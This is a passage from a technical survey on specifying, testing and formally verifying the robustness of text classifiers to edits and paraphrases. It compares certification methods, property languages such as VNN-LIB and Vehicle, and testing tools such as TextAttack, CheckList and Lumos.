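| Attack, distance 1 | 62.20 | 45.26 | 67.43 | 92.00 |
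| Exhaustive, distance 1 | 62.07 | 45.22 | 67.43 | 92.00 |
| Certified with intervals, distance 1 | 29.10 | 19.00 | 61.50 | 91.33 |
| Certified with LipsLev, distance 1 | 38.80 | 18.69 | 31.37 | 91.33 |
| Attack, distance 2 | 46.47 | 26.11 | 59.77 | 79.33 |
| Certified with LipsLev, distance 2 | 13.93 | 1.83 | 5.90 | 75.33 |

LipsLev's advantage is speed. On AG News it took about 0.01 seconds per text, while enumeration, which runs the network on every string at distance one, took 29 seconds. The interval method took even longer because it runs part of the network on every string before building a box. At distance one, enumeration is the better choice for anyone who can spare half a minute per text, since it gives the exact answer. At distance two, the sets of strings were too large for either enumeration or the interval method.

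The LipsLev certificates are loose because G has to allow for the worst possible edit in every text. The good results on Fake-News come from only 50 texts.

The proof covers any number of convolutional layers, each of which contributes a factor to the constant, but all the networks in these experiments have just one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Changing one character changes the tokenizer's output unpredictably. Transformers that take characters as input perform poorly on tasks such as classifying IMDB reviews. Finally, attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies its inputs together, so the effect of a small change grows with the size of the inputs.

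### Rules and networks

The table below shows the guarantee available for each pair of rule and network. "Proof" means a deterministic certificate, and a dash means that none of these methods provides one.

| Rule | Convolutional | LSTM | One-layer, left-to-right transformer | Deeper transformer | Smoothed classifier, any base network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a symbol with one from a list | Proof | Proof | Proof | Proof, small models | Statistical |
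| Swap adjacent symbols | Proof possible; so far used only in training | Proof | Possible in principle | – | Statistical |
| Delete or duplicate a word | – | Proof | Proof for duplication | – | Statistical |
| Any character or token edits up to distance k | Proof; tested only with one layer | – | – | – | Statistical |
| Reorder words freely | – | – | – | – | Statistical |
| Rewrite a clause, as in the passive voice | – | – | – | – | Statistical, if within the radius |

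For deeper transformers, every cell below the first row is empty. Unsmoothed networks have no proof method for free reordering or for rewriting clauses, and only convolutional ones have a method for edit distance. Convolutional networks also have no method for word deletion, because deleting even a short word takes several character edits, usually more than LipsLev can certify.

Enumeration can still fill an empty cell when the set is small, such as the set of texts made by deleting one word. It works for a transformer of any size.

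## General property languages and the gap between sentences and vectors

Each checker for string rules works with one family of networks. Researchers who verify networks of all kinds, including image classifiers and vehicle controllers, have built general property languages such as VNN-LIB, Vehicle and CAISAR. An author states a property once in one of these languages, and a standard verifier checks it. The properties concern the numbers that enter and leave a network, so an author working with text must first turn a set of strings into a region of vectors.

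### One property, written twice

The toy network from the first section calls a review positive if ReLU(2a − b) is below 0.5, where a is 0.1 for "movie" or 0.15 for "film", and b is 0 or 0.2. In Vehicle, an author could write the robustness property like this:

```
@network
score : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
robust = forall x .
  (0.10 <= x ! 0 and x ! 0 <= 0.15 and
   0.00 <= x ! 1 and x ! 1 <= 0.20)
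  => not (0.5 <= score x ! 0)
```

- The first two lines declare a network called "score", which takes two real numbers and returns one. Its weights are in a separate file.
- The "@property" line marks the formula that the verifier has to prove.
- "forall x" ranges over all pairs of real numbers.
- The next two lines restrict x to a box. "x ! 0" is the first number of the pair, because positions count from zero.
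- The last line says what must follow for every x in the box: the output is not 0.5 or more.

A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample instead. In the older version of the language, the same problem takes three lines:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.10 X0) (<= X0 0.15)))
(assert (and (<= 0.00 X1) (<= X1 0.20)))
(assert (<= 0.5 Y0))
```

X0 and X1 are the inputs and Y0 is the output. The verifier looks for numbers that satisfy all three lines. The output never exceeds 0.3, so no such numbers exist and the property holds. For a network with a score for each label, the last line would list the possible failures, joined by "or". Each failure is a different label scoring at least as high as the correct one.

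Neither text mentions "movie" or "film". The author has to look up their values and write down the bounds.

### VNN-LIB and its second version

The annual verification competition adopted VNN-LIB in its second year. Version 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB, a language for logic solvers, and had no formal grammar. According to Ladner and colleagues, each tool therefore had its own parser and accepted slightly different queries.

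Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) list further limits in *The CAISAR Platform*. Queries grow with the size of the network's input because each input number needs a lower and an upper bound, so a sentence vector of 384 numbers needs 768 bounds. A query cannot relate several networks to each other. It also doesn't record processing, such as rescaling, that other software applies to the input before it reaches the network.

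Alberti and colleagues describe VNN-LIB specifications as conjunctions of linear constraints, but the competition rules also allow constraints joined by "or". This matters for text because "or" lets one query cover several separate boxes.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. It gives the language a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query can now declare several networks with several inputs and outputs, refer to values in hidden layers, and specify the precision of a network's numbers, such as 32-bit or 64-bit. Verifiers often treat these numbers as exact reals, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network's rounded arithmetic.

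The networks stay in separate files, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of the types and operations that any model format must supply. A new release of ONNX requires a new theory but not a new query language. They also formalised the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its definitions are consistent.

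In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these versions and fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered an unknown construct. The organisers want to move fully to 2.0 next year. The complaint about multiple networks is therefore out of date, but the complaint about unrecorded input processing still applies to any processing step outside the network file.

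### Vehicle and CAISAR

Vehicle is a functional language whose specifications consist of typed expressions and functions. The compiler in *Vehicle* (2022) translates specifications into queries for the verifier Marabou and into Agda code. *Vehicle* (2024) adds training, so the same specification can be used to train a network, verify it and export the result. A compiler might, for instance, turn the last line of the toy property into a penalty equal to the amount by which the output exceeds 0.5. Vehicle's types can contain values such as the length of a list, so the compiler can reject a reference to the third number of a pair.

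In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extend the export to four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Their running example is a car that a small network steers through a crosswind. A neural network verifier checks that the network satisfies a short inequality whenever its last two sensor readings are within 3.25 of zero. The theorem prover assumes this and proves that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives, provided that wind changes and sensor errors stay within stated limits.

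CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs, and uses its language, WhyML. A specification can load several networks and a dataset, then require a property to hold for every row of the data. One example requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 when both receive the same five inputs. Many verifiers cannot take such a property directly, so CAISAR edits the networks' computation graphs to produce queries that these verifiers accept. It supports nine verifiers, including winners of the competition.

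### Vectors in place of strings

Vehicle has types for truth values, real numbers, functions, arrays and array indices, but not for strings. CAISAR has strings, which its examples use for file names, but it applies networks only to vectors.

VNN-LIB 2.0 comes closest, because it allows a network's inputs to be whole numbers. If the network file includes the table of word embeddings, a query could require the third token to be the number for either "film" or "movie". However, every input has a fixed size, so a text with a deleted word needs padding or a separate query. The query's author must also write out the permitted combinations, since the language has no operation for applying a rewrite rule. A verifier that replaced the two token numbers with the range between them would include unrelated words, because token numbers are not ordered by meaning.

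To see what is missing, let E be the encoder, which turns a string into a vector, and let N be the network that classifies the vector. The author wants to know that

for all z in S(x), N(E(z)) = y.

The verifier proves a statement about a box B:

for all v in B, N(v) = y.

The second statement implies the first only together with a third:

for all z in S(x), E(z) is in B.

General languages help with the statement about the box, but the specification's author has to establish the third statement by other means. This is easy for word substitutions when the network looks up one fixed vector per word, because the boxes of Jia and colleagues contain the vectors for every permitted string. There is no equally easy way to do this for an encoder that processes the whole sentence.

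Researchers use the term "embedding gap" for both this difficulty and a simpler one. A car's controller may receive speeds and distances rescaled to small numbers, while the engineer thinks in metres. A line of arithmetic in the specification can describe that conversion. For text, the conversion from sentences to vectors may require a transformer with millions of parameters, and most vectors in a box correspond to no sentence.

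### From a sentence to a box

The usual bridge is to build the box from examples. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, present a Python library that prepares text datasets and networks for two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou. *NLP Verification*, a later study by the same group, sets out the full procedure:

1. Generate variants of a sentence. "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" might yield six variants with one edited word each, such as "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?"
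2. Embed the original and its variants with a sentence encoder.
3. Enclose the seven vectors in a box by taking the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.
4. Train a small classifier on the points in each box where its error is highest.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout the box.

Rotating the vectors before the third step makes the box tighter. For example, the smallest axis-aligned box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a square of area 1. Rotating the points by 45 degrees about the origin can put both on one axis, which shrinks the box to a line segment. A convex hull would fit even more tightly, but the time to construct one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

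This procedure does not establish the third statement, because the box contains a sample of variants rather than all of S(x). Inserting one letter between the "r" and the "t" of "robot" can produce 101 different strings, and the generator produces only a few of them. A verified box therefore guarantees the label for the sampled variants and any other sentences that fall inside it, but not for every string the edit rules allow.

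Running the encoder on every member of S(x) before drawing the box would fix this, but the box would then be unnecessary, because running the classifier on those same vectors would settle the question exactly.

### What stays outside the proof

The proof covers only the classifier, which is the last step of the system, and not the tokenizer or encoder before it. In the main experiments of *NLP Verification*, the classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has 4,226 parameters in layers of 128 and 2 units, while the encoder has 22 million parameters. If an engineer updates the tokenizer or the encoder, the same sentences get new vectors, and the old boxes no longer apply to them.

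The proof also doesn't cover the generator. The study generated rephrasings with Polyjuice, a model that rewrites sentences, and Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. Two annotators checked a sample and found that Vicuna's rephrasings of one dataset kept their label in only 78% and 70% of cases. If a rephrasing changes the correct label, its vector still goes into the box, and the verifier then proves the wrong label for it.

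A verified box also doesn't help much when a new sentence arrives. The operator has to compute the sentence's vector to check whether it is in the box, and running the small classifier on that vector gives the label directly. The proof is useful beforehand, as assurance about untried sentences, and its value depends on how many of them will fall into a verified box.

### How many paraphrases the boxes capture

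Casadio and colleagues first looked at this gap in 2022 with R-U-A-Robot, a collection of questions people might ask a chatbot, labeled positive if they ask whether it is a machine and negative otherwise. One box around the vectors of all 1,904 positive training questions contained 74.26% of the positive test questions, but also 7.25% of the negative ones. After they rotated the box and shrank it to exclude negative questions, it contained 39.46% of the positive test questions and none of the negative ones.

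ERAN could not verify any of these boxes in the encoder's full 384 dimensions, although the classifiers labelled about 95% of the test set correctly. The largest cube it could verify around a single sentence extended 0.001 in each direction, while the closest sentences in the data were 0.05 apart. With the vectors reduced to 30 dimensions, ERAN verified two small boxes, which held six and three nearly identical questions, such as "who am i chatting with?" with and without a typo.

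*NLP Verification* introduces two measures. Verifiability is the share of boxes for which a verifier can prove the property. Generalisability is the share of a set of generated variants whose vectors lie in at least one box. The study uses two datasets. The first is R-U-A-Robot, with 3,400 positive sentences, including ambiguous ones. The second has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries, with the medical queries as the positive class. The table compares fixed-size cubes with boxes around edited sentences.

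| Data and boxes | Variants inside (%) | Verified by ERAN (%) | Verified by Marabou (%) | Marabou, after training on the boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot; cubes, ±0.005 | 1.95 | 88.67 | – | – |
| R-U-A-Robot; cubes, ±0.05 | 38.47 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 18.46 |
| R-U-A-Robot; word edits | 47.67 | 1.80 | 11.69 | 45.12 |
| Medical; cubes, ±0.005 | 0.09 | 97.86 | – | – |
| Medical; cubes, ±0.05 | 28.49 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 62.57 |
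| Medical; Polyjuice rewrites | 28.74 | 50.09 | 61.57 | 82.24 |

The small cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants on the medical data. Cubes ten times as wide have 10^30 times the volume in 30 dimensions. They contain many more variants, but most proofs fail. Boxes around real edits are a better compromise. On R-U-A-Robot, they have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more variants, and Marabou verifies far more of the boxes.

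The first column counts variants in all boxes, including those that no verifier could prove. With training, Marabou verifies 45.12% of the word-edit boxes. If these hold an average share of the variants, only about a fifth of all variants lie in a verified box. The last column is also somewhat optimistic because it measures proofs on the boxes used in training, not on boxes around new sentences.

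A second experiment counted only verified boxes. The researchers built each box from up to sixteen variants: five character edits, six word edits and five rephrasings by Vicuna. In the rows with a filter, they discarded variants whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's.

| Data and training | Boxes verified (%) | Variants in verified boxes (%) | Verified boxes with a negative sentence |
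|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot; normal | 2.56 | 2.85 | 1 |
| R-U-A-Robot; on the boxes | 15.92 | 19.00 | 1 |
| R-U-A-Robot; on the boxes, with filter | 21.89 | 21.65 | 3 |
| Medical; normal | 58.71 | 58.82 | 0 |
| Medical; on the boxes | 70.61 | 70.05 | 0 |
| Medical; on the boxes, with filter | 73.47 | 70.60 | 0 |

The 70.6% for medical queries is probably weak evidence about unseen paraphrases. It was computed on 15,530 variants, with the same number of each type as were used to build the boxes, and a variant used to build a box lies in it by construction. If they are the same variants, the second column should closely follow the first. It does, since the filter kept 96.2% of the medical variants, and 96.2% of 73.47% is 70.7%, almost exactly the reported figure.

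The first experiment is a better test because its variants include kinds of edits that were not used to build the boxes, although the same kinds of tools generated them. Neither experiment measures how many paraphrases written by real users would fall inside a verified box.

The encoder also greatly affects the share of boxes that can be verified. With two bigger encoders derived from GPT models, Marabou verified at most 24.92% of the medical boxes. The boxes from these encoders were more than fifty orders of magnitude larger in volume.

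### Sentences of the other class

*NLP Verification* also defines the embedding error as the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence of another class. The highest error was 0.09% (3 of 3,400 boxes), on R-U-A-Robot. These boxes contained 101 of 40,270 variants of negative sentences. On the medical data, no box contained any of 12,709 such variants.

The 0.09% figure understates the problem a little, because the numerator appears to count only verified boxes while the denominator counts all boxes. About 744 boxes were verified, so the rate among those is roughly 0.4%. The measure also depends on which negative sentences the researchers tried, so finding none in a box does not prove that the box contains none.

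One captured variant was "You a chump", derived from the negative question "Are you a chump?" Since the classifier provably labels everything in the box positive, it misclassifies this sentence. Some cases may instead come from doubtful labels. R-U-A-Robot lists "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but scrambling the words of a positive question could produce nearly the same string.

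Such mistakes are tolerable for the intended use. The researchers propose placing the small classifier in front of a large language model as a filter, which would send questions about the chatbot's identity or about medicine to a system with fixed answers. Stating unnecessarily that the chatbot is a machine does little harm, while failing to recognise the question could break the law. The researchers therefore verify only boxes for the positive class. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same use for safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, which the group built from these two datasets.

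### A checker of its own or a standard back end

Users of a general language benefit from every improvement in verifiers. On the same medical boxes and network, the share of proofs rose from 57.36% with ERAN to 82.24% with Marabou and 88.41% with α,β-CROWN. Developers of a new checker for string rules have to make such improvements themselves and find their own mistakes, like the error in the 2021 code that made some of ARC's sets too large. Boxes built from examples can also include free rephrasings that no one knows how to write as a rule.

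In exchange, a checker made for string rules gives a guarantee that an author can read, and that covers every string the rules produce. The proof covers every step from the words to the label, because the network that the checker analyses includes the table of word vectors. With a verified box around the vectors of sampled sentences, the only way to tell whether another sentence is covered is to run the encoder on it.

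The two designs can be combined where the rules are simple. Suppose a review has twenty words with fixed synonym lists, at most two words may be replaced, and the network looks up one vector per word. For each of the 190 pairs of positions, a program can write a box in which those two positions cover their synonyms and the other eighteen stay fixed. Together, the boxes contain every permitted string, so the third statement holds, and VNN-LIB can join them with "or" for any verifier that accepts the network.

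Deletions make this translation much less useful. If up to four stop words can be deleted and two words replaced with synonyms, the 56-token text has 562 deletion patterns and 105 pairs of replaceable words. Using a separate box for each combination takes 59,010 boxes, almost as many as the 68,002 strings they cover. For a recurrent network, ARC needs at most 15 boxes of states for each word of the original, because it can merge strings partway through the text. When a standard verifier receives a query that describes only the network's inputs and outputs, nothing in the query indicates that strings can be merged this way.

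## Transformation libraries and test languages

Users of testing tools describe the changed texts with ordinary programs, usually in Python, and the tools run the classifier on some of the strings these programs return. Unlike the checkers for string rules, these tools do not require a description of which parts of a text a rule can change and what it can put there. Testing works with any classifier, including commercial services whose networks outsiders cannot inspect, and with rewordings that no one knows how to write as a match and a replacement. But testing tools cannot produce certificates, and a passed test covers only the strings the tool tested.

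### Attacks in four parts

Morris, Lifland and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to rate TextFooler's edits, also built a Python framework for such attacks, which they describe in *TextAttack* (2020). A user assembles an attack from a goal, a transformation, a list of constraints and a search method. TextFooler looks like this:

- Goal: the classifier gives any label other than the correct one.
- Transformation: replace one word with a near neighbour in an embedding space.
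- Constraints: leave stop words alone, change no word twice, keep the part of speech, and keep word similarity and sentence similarity above set minimums.
- Search: rank the words by how much the correct label's score drops when the text lacks them. Then replace them in that order, each time with the candidate that lowers the score most, until the label changes.

In one example, TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the sentiment that BERT predicted changed.

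The transformation and the constraints determine S(x), and the search checks the property over that set, so a user can try a better search on the same property. But the framework also offers ready-made attacks from the literature, called recipes, which fix all four parts. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing recipes directly, because the original papers set their constraints and thresholds differently. A higher success rate may come from a better search or from a larger S(x). Constraints can change the success rate greatly, as they did when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's.

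A failed attack shows only that the classifier withstood one search. If twenty words have ten permitted replacements each, TextFooler runs the classifier on at most about 220 texts, while S(x) can have 11^20 members, or about 7 × 10^20.

### Templates and expected changes

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which can also test a classifier on sentences written from scratch. The user writes a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and a list of fillers for each slot. With "didn't" and "can't say I" in the first slot, "love" and "like" in the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" in the third, the tool produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. A language model can suggest fillers, but the user has to sort them. Its suggestions for "I really … the flight" included both "loved" and "regret".

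If the tool runs every combination, a pass holds for every sentence the template can generate. These sentences are artificial, but they can isolate a fault that ordinary accuracy does not show. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film-review sentences with a negation but failed on 84.8% of template sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

Two other kinds of test start from existing texts. In an invariance test, the prediction should stay the same after the text is edited. In a directional test, the prediction should move in a specified direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. The table shows how often three commercial services and two research models failed such tests on airline tweets, mostly in late 2019.

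| Test (failures in %) | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: swap a character with its neighbour | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These tests compare two predictions with each other and need no labels, so a classifier can pass an invariance test by repeating a wrong answer. An invariance test fails only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. For BERT and RoBERTa, a probability of being positive between one third and two thirds counts as neutral. A tweet whose probability drops from 0.68 to 0.65 therefore changes from positive to neutral but still passes.

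The commercial services rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral every time. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

Templates help people find bugs. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those given templates and a list of abilities to test wrote an average of 198 cases per test and found 6.2 bugs they considered worth investigating. Participants with neither aid averaged 7.3 cases per test and 2.2 such bugs.

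### Rules learned from paraphrases

People still have to think of the edits, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, found that even experts do this badly. Their method proposes rewrite rules automatically. The user supplies a classifier and a set of correctly classified sentences, and at the end accepts or rejects the rules. The method has five steps:

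1. Translate each sentence into Portuguese and French and back to get paraphrases, and keep those that change the prediction.
2. Turn each difference into candidate rules over words and parts of speech. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the candidates include "What → Which", "What color → Which color" and "What NOUN → Which NOUN".
3. Discard rules that preserve meaning in fewer than 90% of cases, according to an automatic score. "What → Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
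4. Select a small set of rules that together cause many different errors.
5. Ask people which of these rules really preserve meaning.

The score in the third step uses P(x′|x), the probability that translating x and back gives x′:

score(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

The division is necessary because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them, so each one looks unlikely. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowdworkers' judgements to set the minimum score at 0.0008, so a paraphrase can pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence.

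For a classifier of film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. In the main comparison, 26 experts wrote their own rules and also reviewed 20 learned rules for each task. The learned rules they accepted changed 10.9% of correct predictions about reviews, compared with 3.3% for the rules they wrote. For questions about images, the figures were 14.2% and 3.0%, respectively.

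Human checking was essential for the image questions, where the experts accepted an average of only 8.69 of the 20 rules, compared with 17.32 for reviews. One rejected rule changed "are" to "is", which produced questions like "Where is the water bottles". Retraining the review classifier on texts edited with 16 widely accepted rules cut its error rate on such texts from 12.6% to 3.4%, without reducing its accuracy on unedited texts.

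The finished rules are easy to check exhaustively because each one replaces only its first match in a sentence, so 16 rules applied one at a time give at most 16 new strings. The 2020 language of Zhang and colleagues could express these rules with a match predicate that reads part-of-speech tags.

### A shared library of programs

NL-Augmenter puts no such limits on an edit. A contributor writes a Python class whose "generate" method takes a sentence and returns a list of strings, which it can produce in any way. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues) includes 117 transformations and 23 filters, accepted from 170 submissions. A filter selects existing inputs, for example by length, whereas a TextAttack constraint rejects edited texts.

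At least two reviewers examined each transformation and its sample outputs. They rejected edits that changed the meaning or the label in ways no one could track, but the library still contains edits that change meaning on purpose, such as removing a negation. Contributors choose a tag by hand to describe the effect on meaning. Anyone testing robustness must therefore select suitable transformations first. The outputs also need checking, since one version of "John likes expensive Italian pizzas" called John a fan of "rich and cheap pizzas".

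To test a model, the tool edits a random 20% of the validation data and compares accuracy before and after. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film-review sentences from 94% to 56%. The 22 transformations tagged as always preserving meaning caused a larger average drop than the 20 that might change it. Character edits may explain this, since they leave a text readable but drastically change its tokens.

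A small drop in accuracy can make a classifier seem more robust than it is. One transformation left accuracy on the film-review sentences unchanged, but it had altered only 1% of them. Even when a transformation applies to every sentence, it returns only one version of each by default. If one of five possible versions would change the classifier's label, a random choice misses it 80% of the time. Dhole and colleagues therefore present the library as a measure of average performance and leave the worst case to later work.

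### Properties of several runs

Invariance and directional tests both compare two runs of a classifier. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nomos, a language for properties of this general kind. In a k-safety property, k runs are enough to show a violation. "An applicant with no income should not get a loan" is a 1-safety property, because one run can show a violation. "If an applicant does not get a loan, the same applicant with a lower income should not get one either" is a 2-safety property, because showing a violation takes two runs. Robustness is also a 2-safety property if it requires F(z) = F(x) instead of comparing each prediction with the correct label.

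One of their examples uses hotel reviews that have separate sections for praise and complaints. The property requires that adding another guest's complaints to a review should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
input a;
input b;
var complaintsA := getFeat(a, 1);
var complaintsB := getFeat(b, 1);
var both := strConcat(complaintsA, complaintsB);
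var c := setFeat(a, 1, both);
output labelA;
output labelC;
{
  labelA = predict(a)
  labelC = predict(c)
}
ensures labelA <= labelC;
```

Field 1 of a review holds the complaints, and the labels are 0 for positive and 1 for negative. The property involves three reviews but only two runs of the classifier, because b is never an input to it. A "requires" line could restrict the inputs, and the block in braces can contain any Python code. Nomos compiles the specification into a test program that draws reviews at random from the test set, builds c, runs the classifier and checks the condition on the last line.

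The property is reasonable but not always right. If the second guest wrote "nothing, we loved it" under complaints, adding that comment to the first review could justify a more positive label.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for tabular data, images, speech, text and a simulated moon lander, and ran 5,000 tests per property and model with each of ten random seeds. They found violations of 24 of the properties, including all four for hotel reviews. The review classifier was 82% accurate, and each of its properties had between 756 and 876 distinct violations per 5,000 tests (15% to 18%).

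Four of the six properties without violations held trivially, because they changed an input that almost never affected the models' output. Random testing can also miss real violations. For example, a network that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes should not lower its estimate when the number of earlier offences rises. The ten runs found five violations of this property in total, so at least half of the runs found none in 5,000 tests. The study gives no confidence level for a pass and leaves proofs for all inputs to future work.

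### One name for one edit

The perturber catalogue is a response to a problem with comparing such results. Tran argues that two studies can both report robustness to "typos" and mean different edits. CheckList's typo test swaps neighbouring characters, as in "thakns" for "thanks". *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* simulates a finger hitting the wrong key, as in "rarw" for "rare". A swap in "thanks" changes two positions and one wrong key changes only one, so the two edits never produce the same misspelling of the word. A classifier could be robust to all the misspellings from one edit and fail on all those from the other.

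The catalogue contains three typo transformations. One introduces character-level errors, another imitates human typing, with slipped keys, doubled letters and common misspellings, and the third uses a language model to write natural typos. Each has its own name, so researchers have to state which one they used.

A user calls perturb(text, name, params, seed), and the tool applies one of its 68 edits and returns one string. Each catalogue entry lists the edit's parameters, with their types, defaults and permitted values, and indicates whether the seed affects the result. For example, a padding edit takes the number of line breaks to add. If two studies report the same name, parameters and seed, they applied the same function to their texts, unless the edit calls a language model. In Tran's tests, every edit that does not call a language model gave identical output over 20 repeats for each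 of five seeds.

Users combine edits by passing the output of one call to the next, so the order of the edits matters, unlike in the 2020 language. Capitalising words and then joining them turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

Giving an edit a shared name does not guarantee that it preserves meaning. A language model judged that formatting edits preserved meaning in every case, but that word-level edits did so in only 74% of cases. These rates are rough because they come from six source texts. The tool does not run a classifier or define what counts as a pass or failure, so its user must decide how many seeds to try and whether one changed answer is a failure.

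### When the replacement is a program

How much an author gives up depends on where the replacements come from.

| Source of the replacements | List all of S(x)? | Reproduce a string? | Enclose S(x) in an abstraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule or word list | Yes, if the set is small | Yes | Yes, for some rules and networks |
| Program with a random seed | Only by running every seed | Yes, with the same version | Only after listing the outputs |
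| Call to a language model | No | Not reliably | No practical method |
| Saved outputs of a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only the saved strings |

A program with a seed still defines a finite set of edited versions of a text, but nobody can tell from the code which versions are in it. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. The median call to perturber takes 23.8 microseconds, so running one edit on one text with every seed would take about 28 hours. If a rule instead swaps one pair of neighbouring letters, a person can list the five versions of "thanks" in a few seconds.

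A language model that samples paraphrases from its full softmax distribution gives every token some probability, so in principle it can return any string up to its length limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. The model could also, however rarely, return "The film is terrible" as a paraphrase of praise. If S(x) contains everything that the model might return, a classifier is robust only if it gives all these strings the same label. A specification therefore has to exclude improbable strings or replace the requirement on every string with a statement about probability.

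Always choosing the most probable token produces one output per prompt, but that output can change when the provider updates the model. Tran does not claim that the sixteen rewrites in perturber that call a language model are reproducible. Their validity is also harder to judge than that of a fixed rule. One of them turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judging model rated the two as equivalent. The published table cuts off the rest of the second question, but probably no ending would make the two equivalent.

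An abstraction needs structure that a language model's free rewrites lack. The convex hull adds up the effects of separate edits, and ARC requires the number of symbols each rule reads and writes, but a language model may change every word at once. To enclose the model's outputs without listing them, a checker would have to bound both the rewriting model and the classifier, and current methods can bound only small transformers.

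Saving a model's paraphrases makes the set finite and reproducible. *NLP Verification* built boxes around saved rephrasings from Vicuna. But the specification then covers a fixed list of strings, and the next call to the same model may return a paraphrase not on that list.

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 method uses translation models only to propose rules, so the final specification is a short list of replacements that people have read. The method misses paraphrases that no simple rule describes. In their study, a person changed the classifier's answer by rewording "Where is the blue van?" as "What is the blue van's location?", but the automatic method found no valid paraphrase that changed it.

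## Specifications as probabilistic programs

A specification can give each string in S(x) a probability and limit how often the classifier may fail on strings drawn with those probabilities, instead of requiring the correct label on every string. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for such properties, meant for language models and systems built on them, such as driving assistants and agents. The user writes a program that generates a random prompt, sends it to the system and checks the response. Lumos runs the program many times and returns an interval for the probability that a response is acceptable.

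### Why Lumos samples

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why proofs from a network's weights do not scale to large language models. Outsiders cannot see the weights of commercial models such as GPT-4. Even when the weights are available, the bounds become too loose on large networks to give a conclusive result.

The sets of inputs are also enormous. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^10,000 possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens. One Lumos specification draws medical questions from a graph with more than 100,000 nodes and four million edges. They expect that a deterministic verifier would never reach a conclusion on input sets this large.

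One reason to drop "for all" as the goal is that prompts are so varied that some will always draw a bad response, so a property that must hold for every prompt is false for every model. A probability can still distinguish a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand from one that fails on half of them.

### A program for a prompted classifier

The program below is an illustration in the style of Lumos and does not come from the paper. It tests a language model prompted to classify film reviews.

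```
film    := Node(L{"film"})
movie   := Node(L{"movie"})
picture := Node(L{"picture"})
dull    := Node(L{"dull"})
boring  := Node(L{"boring"})
tedious := Node(L{"tedious"})
e1 := Edge(film, movie)
e2 := Edge(film, picture)
e3 := Edge(dull, boring)
e4 := Edge(dull, tedious)
G := Graph({film, movie, picture, dull, boring, tedious},
           {e1, e2, e3, e4})

estimateProb 0.05 50 "Clopper-Pearson" :
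  noun := sample(meas({film} + NB(film)))
  adj  := sample(meas({dull} + NB(dull)))
  g := noun + adj
  review := format("The {noun} was {adj}.", g)
  answer := L("Is this review positive or negative? " + review)
toEstimate(J_label({answer, "negative"}) = 1)
```

- The first part builds a graph. Each node carries text, written L{…}, and here an edge joins a word to a permitted synonym. NB(film) is the set of nodes joined to "film".
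- "meas" is a function that the user supplies. It gives each item in a set a weight of zero or more, and "sample" draws one item with a probability proportional to its weight. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 for the three nouns would give probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With equal weights, each of the nine possible sentences has a probability of 1/9.
- "format" puts the text of the chosen nodes into the slots of a template.
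- L(…), with round brackets, sends a prompt to the language model and returns its response.
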